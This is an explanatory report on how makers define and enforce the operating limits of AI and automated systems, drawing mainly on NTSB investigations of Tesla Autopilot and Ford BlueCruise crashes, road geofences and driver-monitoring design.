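# Keeping AI systems within their intended operating conditions

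## What intended conditions are and how users leave them

Makers build and test AI systems for particular circumstances, called intended conditions, and may forbid uses outside them. A carmaker may design a steering function for motorways and for a driver who keeps watching the road. A medical company may test an image-reading program only on adults, and a company that sells access to a language model may forbid its customers to screen job applicants with it. Users often take systems outside these conditions, knowingly or not, and the evidence that the systems work acceptably may then no longer apply.

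Three parties affect the conditions in which a system is used. The provider supplies it, the deployer is the organisation that puts it into use, and the user is the person who operates it. When a hospital buys a diagnostic program, the hospital is the deployer and the radiologist is the user. There is usually no deployer between a private motorist and the provider.

### How makers describe the limits

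The most developed way of writing down limits is the car industry's operational design domain (ODD), the set of road types, speeds, weather and other conditions for which engineers designed an automated function. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, adds place, time of day and the presence or absence of particular traffic.

What happens when a car reaches the edge of its ODD depends on its level of automation. iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* defines the levels, which the engineering society SAE International numbers from 0 to 5. At Level 1, a function steers or controls speed. At Level 2, partial driving automation, it does both, and the driver must supervise at all times. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems, which perform the whole driving task while engaged.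 When a Level 2 car leaves its ODD, the driver should already be watching and has to handle the situation. A Level 3 system asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while they get ready. A Level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a stable stop by itself. A Level 5 system is not limited to an ODD.

The level number applies to the function in use at a given moment, so one car can pass through several levels on a single trip. It also describes a role rather than anyone's conduct. Under the standard, a motorist who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver, but is neglecting the job. An attentive human is therefore one of the conditions a Level 2 design depends on, as much as the type of road is.

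A car function usually has a domain that someone can describe. One of the standard's examples is a Level 3 function for traffic jams, which works on access-controlled motorways in dense traffic and needs a human driver once the traffic clears. A system could check most of these conditions with a map, a camera and a speedometer, but the description is still approximate. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) points out that experts traditionally write the ODD early in development and often leave it incomplete. The range of one parameter may be obvious, but the way parameters affect each other is sometimes almost impossible to specify beforehand, especially when weather is involved.

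A system's validated envelope is the set of conditions for which there is test evidence that it works acceptably. This may be narrower than the stated operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions the system is designed for. For example, an ODD can include rain even if nobody has tested the system in heavy rain at night.

The intended domain of a model that interprets images is known mainly through data, because nobody can write down everything the model needs from an image. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes work with a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Its written ODD requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and an aircraft inside a cone of permitted positions and angles that extends 3 nautical miles out. The researchers checked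 the 12,212 synthetic training images in an existing dataset against the cone alone, since the files held no information on weather. Only 7,868 of them, about 64 per cent, lay inside. The researchers removed the rest before training, but another developer might have skipped this check and trained the model on images outside its written ODD. Engineers use two other boundaries that are hard to describe in a manual. They call an input out of distribution if it is unlike the training data, and out of model scope if the particular model gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data.

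An accuracy figure holds only for the mix of cases used to measure it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives a toy example of a program that tells cats from dogs and is right about 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94 per cent accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86. With the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, the figure is 90.7. If the maker has promised 90 per cent, the first tester passes the program and the second fails it. A deployer can therefore leave the validated conditions without submitting any unusual inputs. A dog shelter that adopted this program would get 85 per cent accuracy, even though every photograph fell within the program's purpose.

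Intended conditions are even harder to define for a general language model. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act characterises general-purpose models by their ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and nobody can list all those tasks, let alone test them. Providers publish test results for some tasks. For the rest, customers have a use policy, which is the set of contract terms or licence conditions governing what they may do with the model. A use policy is similar in form to what car engineers call a permissive ODD, which *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) describes as a definition by exclusion, in which everything not ruled out is included.

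A list of forbidden uses resembles a validated envelope only in form. A provider typically forbids a use because it could hurt someone or bring legal trouble, even though the model may be quite good at it. A use that the policy allows, such as summarising leases in a language the provider never tested, may still go badly. A list of forbidden uses, however long, therefore cannot replace a validated envelope. General language models have no complete validated envelope.

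Two legal terms cover all these cases. The intended purpose is the use for which the maker supplies a system, as stated in its instructions, labels and marketing. Because marketing counts, an advertisement that promises more than the manual can widen the intended purpose. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can be expected from predictable human behaviour. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which someone at a customer company uses Microsoft's assistant Copilot to screen CVs, although Microsoft's policy forbids filtering job applications with it. This misuse seems reasonably foreseeable, because Copilot handles a CV as readily as any other document and a person with 300 CVs to read may never have opened the policy.

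### Four ways of leaving

Some users know the limit and cross it on purpose. A driver may hang a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand, or a chatbot customer may present a forbidden request as fiction. Repeating the rule to them achieves little. Barriers are more likely to work, such as a geofence, which is a software limit that allows or blocks a function according to location, or an account check backed by the threat of suspension. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the international rule for approving Level 2 systems, requires carmakers to guard against foreseeable misuse and against unauthorised changes to software and hardware, which a determined owner would try next.

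Users who do not know the limit first need information, which can come from instructions, a dashboard message, or a product name that does not overstate what the product can do. UNECE sets requirements for the material that carmakers present to drivers and discourages misleading terms in advertising, but it concedes that no approval authority can guarantee that drivers read or understand the material. Eligibility checks and locks also help, since they work even on users who do not know why the function will not start.

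Good performance encourages gradual overreliance. UNECE reasons that the better the system is, the more the driver trusts it and the less he supervises it, sometimes to the point of mistaking it for full automation. The car may never leave its permitted roads, but it no longer has an attentive driver. The main countermeasure is a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to infer whether the driver is paying attention to the road and triggers warnings and finally an automatic stop if he is not. These systems track the driver's hands and eyes, but UNECE acknowledges that they cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road and thinking about something else. A clinician who has stopped checking a program's readings poses the same difficulty, usually with no camera monitoring them.

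Sometimes the surroundings change while the user carries on as before. Fog thickens, lane markings end, or a hospital replaces a scanner and the images come out slightly sharper. Deterrence doesn't help when the user is acting in good faith, and training helps only if the user can see the change. The remaining option is a runtime monitor, a component that checks during use whether conditions, inputs or outputs are acceptable. For Level 2 cars, UNECE requires the system to inform the driver in good time when it identifies an approaching boundary, but accepts that these systems may fail to recognise some environmental conditions.

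In practice the four causes are hard to tell apart. Suppose a car is steering itself through fog on a country road where its maker never intended it to do so. The driver may be reckless, uninformed, complacent or slow to notice the fog, and the location log would be the same in every case. Location is enough to enforce a geofence, which works whatever the driver's reason, but it is a poor basis for choosing between a better manual and a better camera, or for deciding who was at fault after a crash.

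### The chain from a stated limit to a record

Every safeguard depends on five steps: someone states the limit, something senses the situation, a rule determines whether the situation is within the limit, the system or a person responds, and someone records what happened. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles covers the middle three steps. It says the vehicle must detect when its defined conditions no longer hold, then reach a safe state by either handing control to a human or bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. Developers who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within the defined conditions may have to restrict those conditions further.

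Under Regulation 171, the manufacturer of a driver-assistance system describes the system's boundaries in its application for approval. While switched on, the system is meant to detect those boundaries. If it detects that it has crossed one, it goes into stand-by, notifies the driver immediately and withdraws its help in a way the driver can control, because a sudden loss of steering support can cause the crash that the safeguard exists to prevent. The manufacturer then monitors the system in service, which provides a record of its operation.

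The weakest point is detecting when a system reaches its limits, and UNECE allows for this. If a system cannot detect one of its declared boundaries, the manufacturer must document this and justify to the approval authority why it does not reduce safety. A car's approved documents can therefore include a limit that the car cannot detect. The problem is worse for language models. A novelist and a poisoner may type the same request, and a filter can read the request, but the use policy often depends on the purpose behind it.

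The steps need not all fall to one party. A printed warning covers only the first and leaves the other four to the reader. The OpenODD standard for driving systems splits the work similarly, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025): manufacturers supply a defined ODD, and operators are responsible for using the system only within it. That split is reasonable when the operator can see the boundary, but it makes less sense for a car with no driver. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported. The draft summarised in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns the manufacturer both the first step, describing the ODD (including weather, lighting and other road users), and the last, investigating and reporting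 safety-relevant events in service.

### Misses, false blocks and displacement

A safeguard can fail by letting through use outside the intended conditions (a miss) or by stopping acceptable use (a false block). *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposed closely related measures for runtime monitors: safety gain for the danger a monitor removes, residual hazard for the danger that remains, and availability cost for the useful operation it prevents.

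The runway experiment gives an idea of how many correct readings monitors reject in order to catch errors. Without a monitor, the model made an error on 20.2 per cent of the test images. Three monitors in series cut the share of images with an uncaught error to 10.5 per cent, but they also rejected correct readings amounting to 31.1 per cent of all images. About half the errors still got through, and the monitors rejected nearly two-fifths of the correct readings. Dario and colleagues judge that level of availability insufficient for safety-critical use.

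They judge rejections by whether the model was right, which is not quite the same as whether the aircraft was inside its permitted cone. In some of those rejected images, the aircraft may have been outside the cone even though the model found the runway. Rejecting those images would have been correct under the written ODD. A false-block rate means little unless its author defines acceptable use.

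Neither rate measures what people do after a safeguard stops them. Displacement occurs when a blocked user switches to a less protected mode or product, which still appears as a success in the safeguard's own log. For example, a driver whose assistance has shut off may switch to plain cruise control with no camera on his face, and a chatbot user may download a model that has no filter.

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. For outside use it helps to split the probability in two:

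**harm from outside use = chance of leaving × chance of a miss × expected harm once outside**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that drivers make 100,000 trips with an assistance function, that 2 per cent of the trips leave the intended conditions, and that each of those trips carries an expected harm of £200. Without a safeguard, the total expected harm is £400,000. A safeguard that misses a quarter of the trips outside those conditions reduces it to £100,000, or £1 per trip (0.02 × 0.25 × £200). Suppose also that each false block costs £20 in delay and annoyance, and that a fifth of the drivers whom the safeguard rightly stops turn to something less protected, with an expected harm of £500 each. The table adds a stricter setting of the same safeguard.

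| Invented figures for 100,000 trips | No safeguard | Moderate setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outside trips missed | 100% | 25% | 10% |
| Harm from missed trips | £400,000 | £100,000 | £40,000 |
| Share of acceptable trips blocked | 0% | 3% | 15% |
| Cost of false blocks | £0 | £58,800 | £294,000 |
| Harm from displacement | £0 | £150,000 | £180,000 |
| Total | £400,000 | £308,800 | £514,000 |

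On these figures, the strict setting has by far the fewest misses but leaves everyone worse off than having no safeguard. But if a trip outside the intended conditions carried an expected harm of £2,000, and everything else stayed the same, the strict setting would cost the least of the three.

Multiplying the factors also hides some dependence between them. People who leave the intended conditions on purpose try to defeat the sensor, so the miss rate is probably highest among them. A driver who trusts the safeguard to stop him may leave those conditions more often than he would without it. The third factor should include only the extra harm, because some of the people who crash on a country road with the function engaged would have crashed there driving by hand.

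## Limiting the roads on which driver assistance will engage

Road type is one of the few intended conditions that a car's software can check before the driver switches on driver assistance. A road geofence uses this check to let the system engage only on roads the maker has approved. Ford's Level 2 system, BlueCruise, is a well-documented example because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined it after two fatal crashes in 2024. The BlueCruise details below come from the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

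### From a satellite fix to an engaged system

1. A satellite receiver estimates the car's position. In the open the error is usually a few metres, and it grows near tall buildings.
2. Software matches the estimate to a road on a stored map, choosing the road that best fits the car's position, heading and recent path.
3. The software looks up that road's attributes, such as its class, lane widths, curves and speed limit.
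4. It compares the road with an allowed list. Ford calls its approved roads Blue Zones. They are limited-access highways, which traffic joins and leaves only by ramps, and they must have detailed mapping, lanes within a set range of widths and no curve tighter than a set radius.
5. Other sensors check the conditions of the moment. BlueCruise needs visible markings on both sides of the lane, a car in the middle of it, a driver who is looking ahead and some force on the steering wheel. Hands-free mode also has a top speed of 80 mph.
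6. If every check passes, the system engages and a symbol on the instrument panel shows the driver which mode is on.
7. Most of the checks continue during the drive. When one fails, or the approved road ends, the driver has to take back some or all of the work.

A map makes the last step easier because it shows where an approved road ends. The software can therefore warn the driver in advance, which it can't always do for fog. At 70 mph, a ten-second warning has to start about 1,000 feet before the boundary.

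BlueCruise can also switch from hands-free to a hands-required mode instead of ceasing to steer. The NTSB found two such changes in the data from one of the crash trips but could not tell what caused them. Each time, the driver got a message to hold the wheel, and the car detected his hands within two seconds, which is quick, though a car at 75 mph travels about 220 feet in that time.

### Wrong roads and old maps

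A lane on an American interstate is normally 12 feet (3.7 metres) wide, so a position error of five metres can place a car in the next lane or on a service road alongside. Parallel roads are difficult to tell apart because a car may have the same heading on either, and a street underneath an elevated motorway has almost the same coordinates as the motorway. A camera that reads road signs helps, as does the car's history, since a car that has not come up a ramp is probably not on the motorway.

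If the software places a car on the motorway when it is actually on the service road, driver assistance can engage where it shouldn't. The opposite mistake blocks it on the motorway, where it should be available. A maker can require a closer match between the car's position and the map before the system engages, but drivers near junctions will then be refused more often on suitable roads.

Maps also go out of date. If a road authority adds a crossroads to an approved highway, the system will keep engaging there until someone corrects the list. Installing every update does not entirely solve this. Both of the crashed Fords had the latest available map data, and one of those maps still had the wrong speed limit for a stretch of roadworks.

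### Williston, Delray Beach and recommendation H-17-41

The case for road geofences in Level 2 cars goes back to a crash near Williston, Florida, on 7 May 2016. A Tesla Model S was travelling at 74 mph with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. A truck turned left across the highway, and the Tesla hit the side of its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. The NTSB calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other.

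Autopilot could not reliably detect vehicles crossing its path, and neither could automatic emergency braking systems across the industry. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers, none said that its braking in cars up to the 2016 model year was designed for such collisions. Road type therefore matters a great deal for these systems, because limited-access highways have no crossing traffic.

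Tesla instructed drivers in its manual to use Autopilot only on limited-access roads, but the software also engaged on other roads. The car could have identified the type of road from its satellite positioning and commercial road data, and Tesla's software already restricted Autopilot according to speed, seat belts and the presence of a vehicle ahead. After the crash, Tesla used the road type to adjust how soon the car warned drivers who let go of the wheel, but Autopilot still engaged on any road with adequate lane markings.

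In 2017 the NTSB recommended that Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla build safeguards into their Level 2 cars to limit the systems to the conditions for which they were designed (H-17-41). It also recommended that NHTSA develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so (H-17-38). The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, and NHTSA (2018) replied that it planned no further action on H-17-38 and asked the board to close it. NHTSA preferred to wait for evidence of a defect and then use its existing powers.

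Five of the six manufacturers responded, and the NTSB rated their responses as acceptable. Tesla sent no formal reply. An NTSB spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that this was unusual because most recipients respond within the prescribed 90 days.

A carmaker could give an acceptable response to the recommendation without having a working geofence. Fortune (2022) was too sweeping in reporting that other carmakers limited their systems to limited-access divided highways. Ford had no Level 2 cars when the recommendation went out, but by 2022 it was selling one whose hands-required mode had no restriction on road type.

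The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes the second Florida crash, which happened in Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. A man driving to work in a Tesla Model 3 set the cruise control to 69 mph on a highway with a 55 mph limit, then switched on the automatic steering 2.4 seconds later. A truck came out of a farm driveway and crossed in front of him at about 11 mph. Neither he nor the car braked, and the car struck the trailer 9.9 seconds after he had switched on the automatic steering, killing him.

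Within a five-mile stretch, 34 side roads and private driveways joined the highway, and there were 17 places to cross the median. The highway may still have looked like a suitable road because it had a median.

With a geofence, the driver would have had to steer the car himself during those last ten seconds. It is hard to know whether that would have saved him, because he could still have used cruise control and the truck driver had failed to give way. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB put the truck driver's failure and the Tesla driver's inattention first. It listed as contributing factors Tesla's failure to limit where Autopilot worked and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

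### Who decides whether a road is suitable

Tesla argued that the geofence was based on a misunderstanding of Level 2 systems. It told the NTSB that limits based on an operational design domain do not apply to these systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said Autopilot was safe on both divided and undivided roads as long as the driver stayed attentive and ready to take over.

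This argument has some merit. A driver who actually watches for trucks on side roads loses little safety by using the function on an ordinary road, and may know more about that road than the map shows. A geofence based on road class would also block the system on some quiet, straight roads where it works well.

The NTSB replied in *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020), its report on another fatal Autopilot crash, in Mountain View, California. The SAE standard that Tesla had cited does give Level 2 systems an operational design domain, and describes it as limited. But the board's main objection was practical. Research shows that people are poor at supervising automation for long periods, and many drivers do not know the system's limits well enough to judge where to use it. The NTSB wrote that Tesla had built "a system designed to fail"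 by relying on drivers to be both attentive and knowledgeable.

The disagreement is about whether it is reasonable to assume that drivers pay constant attention. If it is, a geofence is mostly an inconvenience. The evidence favours the NTSB, which found inattentive drivers in all four of the Autopilot crashes it had investigated by then. Tesla's argument that the driver sets the limit on where the system is used is also hard to reconcile with its own manual, which said that the automatic steering was intended only for highways and limited-access roads.

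The NTSB also asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the ability to use Autopilot outside its intended domain posed an unreasonable risk, according to NHTSA's reply (2020). In October 2021 the NTSB's chair raised the matter directly with Tesla, as reported in PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate*. She objected that Tesla was testing new functions on public roads before addressing the design shortcomings the board had identified. Autopilot's lack of a road limit later came before a Florida jury in the Benavides case.

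### How many crashes a road limit could prevent

In *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA examined 191 crashes in which drivers had reportedly been using Autopilot or related Tesla features. It excluded 85 because outside factors, such as another vehicle's actions, had played a part or because there was too little information. In about a quarter of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be use of the system in surroundings where the owner's manual warned of limitations.

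A road geofence could not have prevented all of the roughly 26 crashes (a quarter of 106) in NHTSA's category, which includes crashes in rain, snow or ice as well as crashes on roads other than limited-access highways. A geofence would still let the system engage on a wet limited-access highway, where a car could slide off the road. NHTSA did not publish how many crashes were of each kind.

The figure is not a strict upper limit either. NHTSA identified inadequate driver response as the main factor in about half of the 106 crashes, and some of those drivers may also have been on unsuitable roads. The Delray Beach crash could fit either description. The 191 crashes are also not a random sample, because NHTSA picked them for having good data and seeming typical of wider patterns.

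The same investigation began with a different kind of crash, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency and road-maintenance vehicles. All 16 such crashes that NHTSA analysed happened on controlled-access highways, where a road geofence would have permitted Autopilot.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes the larger set of crashes the agency had gathered by the time it closed the case. Of 467 relevant crashes, 211 were frontal collisions that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or make less severe. In another 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automated steering and the car left the road. In the other 145, or 31 per cent, the car left a slippery road. The summary has no category for unsuitable road types, so it cannot fill the gap left by the 2022 review. It does suggest that a limit based on weather or grip might have prevented many crashes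 that a road limit would not.

### Ford's two modes

How much a geofence limits driver assistance depends on what the car allows outside it. In the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, BlueCruise's hands-free mode works only in Blue Zones and only up to 80 mph, but the hands-required mode has no restriction on road type and works up to 113 mph. The hands-required mode does need lane markings, a minimum lane width and bends that are not too tight, but many ordinary roads meet those conditions.

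When a driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car stays automated but changes to hands-required mode. The lower speed limit therefore determines whether the driver may let go of the wheel and has little effect on how fast the car can go. Similarly, a driver without the subscription required for hands-free driving can still combine cruise control with lane centring on roads outside the Blue Zones.

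The second mode monitors the driver more strictly, checking for force on the steering wheel as well as watching the driver's eyes. It gives its first warning after 15 seconds without any force. A reasonable argument for offering this mode is that a driver leaving a Blue Zone keeps some help and has to hold the wheel, instead of switching to plain cruise control. But the hazards outside the Blue Zones include crossing traffic, cyclists and pedestrians, and the Mach-E's emergency braking detects cyclists and pedestrians only up to 50 mph, less than half the second mode's top speed.

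The NTSB approved of the geofence on hands-free driving because the geofence does not depend on drivers obeying a manual. It warned that the other mode could engage in unsuitable places and called 113 mph "clearly excessive". Both cars in the two crashes it was investigating were in hands-free mode on Blue Zone roads, so neither concern explains the crashes.

In the first crash, on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane, killing the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia and killed their drivers. Both crashes happened in the dark, with the Fords travelling at more than 70 mph, and neither the Fords nor their drivers braked. The NTSB attributed both crashes chiefly to inattentive drivers, one of whom was also drunk.

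These crashes show that driver assistance can be permitted on roads where the car cannot handle every hazard. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for a stationary vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this design because a sign or bridge can resemble a stopped car at long range, and braking hard by mistake on a motorway is also dangerous. Emergency braking remained available, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect current emergency braking systems to react with enough confidence in such conditions.

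Hands-free mode was permitted up to 80 mph, although one of its main protections against hitting a stopped car did not work above 65 mph. The owner's manual did not mention that threshold. Excluding roads with junctions makes sense for a system that cannot detect crossing traffic, but cars break down on motorways too. A lower top speed would have been more useful against that hazard than a shorter list of roads.

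### Roadworks inside the permitted area

The Philadelphia crash also happened in a long-term work zone. The road authority had shifted the lanes, narrowed them from 12 feet to 11 and lowered the speed limit from 55 to 45 mph. Eleven feet was still wide enough for a Blue Zone. Roadworks alone do not cause BlueCruise to disengage, though closed or very narrow lanes usually do.

Data from the car show that hands-free mode was on 86 seconds before the crash, when the car was traveling at 78 mph. At the speeds recorded, the car was then still well short of the first 45 mph sign, which stood 5,217 feet from the point of impact. The car passed signs at four places and was traveling at 72 mph when it hit the first stationary vehicle.

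The map still gave the limit as 55 mph, but the car could have found the correct limit of 45 mph through an optional function called Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control. The function reads speed signs with a camera and uses the camera's reading when it differs from the map. The NTSB thought the camera should have been able to read the signs. Ford let drivers set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above the limit, so the function would have allowed at most 65 mph. The car was going faster than that, so the NTSB concluded that the function was off. Even with a correct map, a working camera and the function switched on, the car could have been travelling at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone.

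A maker could remove work zones from the allowed list as soon as road authorities report them. That would need reliable live data, and it could produce many false blocks. The Philadelphia project, for example, was due to last several years, and nobody was working there when the crash happened at 3.16 in the morning. The NTSB counted hands-free use in work zones with reduced speed limits among BlueCruise's deficiencies, but did not ask Ford to prohibit it. It recommended that emergency braking always be on during BlueCruise use and that the speed tolerance account for traffic and road complexity. This seems better than blocking work zones, because the hazard changes from week to week, provided that the camera reads the signs.

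### Super Cruise, Tesla and the choice of list

General Motors took a stricter approach with Super Cruise, which it introduced in 2017. The original system steered only on highways that GM had mapped in advance. On other roads, drivers could still use adaptive cruise control, but the system would not steer even if they kept their hands on the wheel.

GM's network originally covered about 130,000 miles of divided, limited-access highway in the United States and Canada. In 2022 GM announced an expansion to 400,000 miles, including some undivided highways, and in 2024 it announced another to about 750,000. Undivided highways have oncoming traffic and junctions, the hazards that made the Williston road unsuitable for Autopilot.

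This does not necessarily conflict with H-17-41. Under the recommendation, makers should keep a system within the conditions they designed it for, but they decide what those conditions are. A maker can comply by restricting the system or by designing it for more conditions. Adding roads is legitimate if test evidence supports it, but a geofence enforces the maker's list of roads whether or not that evidence exists.

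Tesla has mostly widened the range of roads its systems are designed for. It offers a more capable Level 2 product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), for city streets as well as motorways, so a geofence based on road class would exclude few roads. For Autopilot, it has relied on warnings and checks on the driver. The 2023 recall strengthened these but did not restrict the system to limited-access roads. NHTSA found a mismatch before that recall between Autopilot's weak controls on use and the large share of the driving it did.

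### When DJI took its geofence away

Makers rarely remove a geofence, but the Chinese drone manufacturer DJI has done so. For more than a decade, its software kept its drones out of some restricted areas, such as the surroundings of major airports, unless the pilot obtained an unlock. In January 2025 DJI replaced these blocks in the United States with warnings that pilots can dismiss. It had begun making the same change in Europe a year earlier.

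DJI's reasons resembled Tesla's. It argued that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight and that aviation authorities had not required manufacturers to impose geofences. Pilots with official permission also had to get a separate unlock from DJI, which delayed legitimate work, including emergency services' work. The authorities also had a new tool, Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone in flight much as a number plate identifies a car.

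The change replaced a barrier with information and deterrence. A warning should be enough for a pilot who did not know about the airport, and Remote ID may discourage one who did. Neither physically stops a determined pilot, though people could also bypass the old system by modifying the software. The comparison with cars is imperfect because a drone pilot receives the warning at the restricted place, whereas a Tesla driver may have seen the road limits only in a manual.

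Incident figures cannot show whether the change did harm. The US aviation regulator publishes reports of drones near aircraft and airports, but most come from aircraft pilots, who can seldom identify a drone's make and cannot know whether its operator dismissed a warning.

### Missing evidence on crashes

No study appears to isolate the effect of a road geofence on crashes. Comparing GM's or Ford's crash rate with Tesla's would not isolate it, because the systems also differ in their sensors, driver monitoring and customers. A system confined to motorways will also look safer per mile simply because motorways have fewer crashes than other roads.

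The basic data are also poor. In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles driven with such systems switched on. In 2026 the NTSB closed that request as unmet and replaced it with a request for better recording in each car. Even the crash counts are incomplete. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB's investigators.

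A carmaker could test a geofence by adding it through a software update to only some cars of one model. Researchers would then compare the two groups' total crashes per mile on the excluded roads, including crashes during manual driving. Counting only crashes with the system engaged would make almost any geofence look successful, because the system would no longer engage on those roads.

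## Monitoring the driver and responding to inattention

A Level 2 system relies on an attentive driver to notice what it misses. A car cannot check the driver's attention as easily as it can check the type of road or the lane markings.

The drivers in the two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 were not paying attention, but the NTSB found that each car's driver monitoring system had recorded its driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

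### What a wheel sensor and a camera can infer

The older kind of monitor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. The software treats a small force as a sign that a hand is on the wheel, and the hand as a sign that the driver is paying attention. But a driver who is watching the road with a hand resting lightly on the wheel may apply too little force and get a warning, while one who is reading a phone may apply enough force with the other hand to avoid it.

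Early versions of Autopilot also stayed on for long periods without detecting the driver's hands on the steering wheel. On the trip that ended in the 2016 Williston crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and detected force from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

The Mountain View crash showed the same weakness. In March 2018 a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane on a California motorway and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver, who had been playing a game on his phone. In the last six seconds before the crash, the car detected no hands on the wheel and gave no warning. The NTSB had asked six carmakers in 2017 to find a better measure of attention than wheel force, and it repeated the request after this crash. It now rates five of the responses as acceptable and one as unacceptable.

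A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. In the Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. The software then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instruments, the central screen or the footwell, and counts the driver as attentive only if that zone is the windscreen.

A camera cannot detect whether a driver's mind is wandering, and even a driver who has seen a hazard may not act. The NTSB cites work by Victor and colleagues (2018) on drivers who noticed a hazard but expected the automation to handle it.

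Ford designed its camera system to detect distraction, not drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate function monitors the driver's steering for signs of drowsiness, so it works only while the driver is steering.

### From the first alert to a stop

BlueCruise treats a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road, during which a car at 75 mph travels 550 feet. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the car first shows a message there, then adds a chime three seconds later if the driver still has not looked up. If the driver is looking anywhere else, the message and chime start together. The car then adds a continuous sound and an alert the driver can feel.

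If the driver ignores all of these, the car brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it can detect the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, or stops completely if it cannot detect the lines. Braking comes last, presumably because a crawling or stationary car in a motorway lane is a serious hazard to everyone behind it.

Some manufacturers also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly ignore alerts. A suspension comes too late to protect anyone on the trip that triggered it, but the prospect of losing the feature gives drivers a reason to respond to alerts sooner.

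### San Antonio: four seconds out of five

The San Antonio driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. He was therefore looking away for four seconds and at the road for one. (The NTSB's factual section says that his forward glances lasted at most 0.4 seconds in total, but the individual times in its analysis add up to one second.)

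Ford's five-second timer restarted whenever the camera detected a forward gaze, even for 0.2 seconds. The driver's longest look at the screen was 1.6 seconds, so the timer never got near five. Each look was also shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for tasks on in-car screens. The software rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence. Two weeks later, he also told Ford that "he was definitely paying attention to the road".

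Shortly beforehand, a driver who was steering manually avoided the same stationary Honda with a lane change that she described as faster than usual. The NTSB concluded that the Ford driver also had adequate opportunity to see the Honda and steer away.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, sets stricter criteria for driver monitoring in cars seeking its top ratings. The 2022 Mach-E did not have to meet them, but they show what other designs can do.

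| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP criteria |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not added together | Detected once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Forward gaze that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Can pass as looking at the road | System must detect it |

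The NTSB estimated that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, well over Euro NCAP's limit of ten. It added the last four seconds of looking away to two earlier looks that had triggered alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. Each of these earlier looks lasted at least five or eight seconds, depending on where he was looking, which the transmitted data do not include.

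The timing makes the estimate less certain than it seems. An alert 29 seconds before the crash means the driver had already looked away for at least five seconds, but most of that time must have fallen before the 30-second period began. Within that period, his recorded looks away total at least 10 to 13 seconds. He may have looked away for longer, because the detailed gaze record covers only the last five seconds.

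The gaps also make it impossible to say whether Euro NCAP's rule would have produced another warning. If he never looked ahead for two full seconds between the first long look and the second, the total would have reached ten seconds by the second alert, when the car was about 880 feet from the Honda. But he could have looked ahead for two seconds in the short gap between that alert and the start of the detailed record. That would have restarted the count, and the last four seconds would not have triggered a warning.

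An earlier alert might not have helped much. Ford's system alerted the driver eight seconds before the crash, and within three seconds he was looking at the screen again. The rule for resetting the alert timer was probably the more serious weakness, because a glance at the road restarted the timer even when it was too short for the driver to recognise a stopped car.
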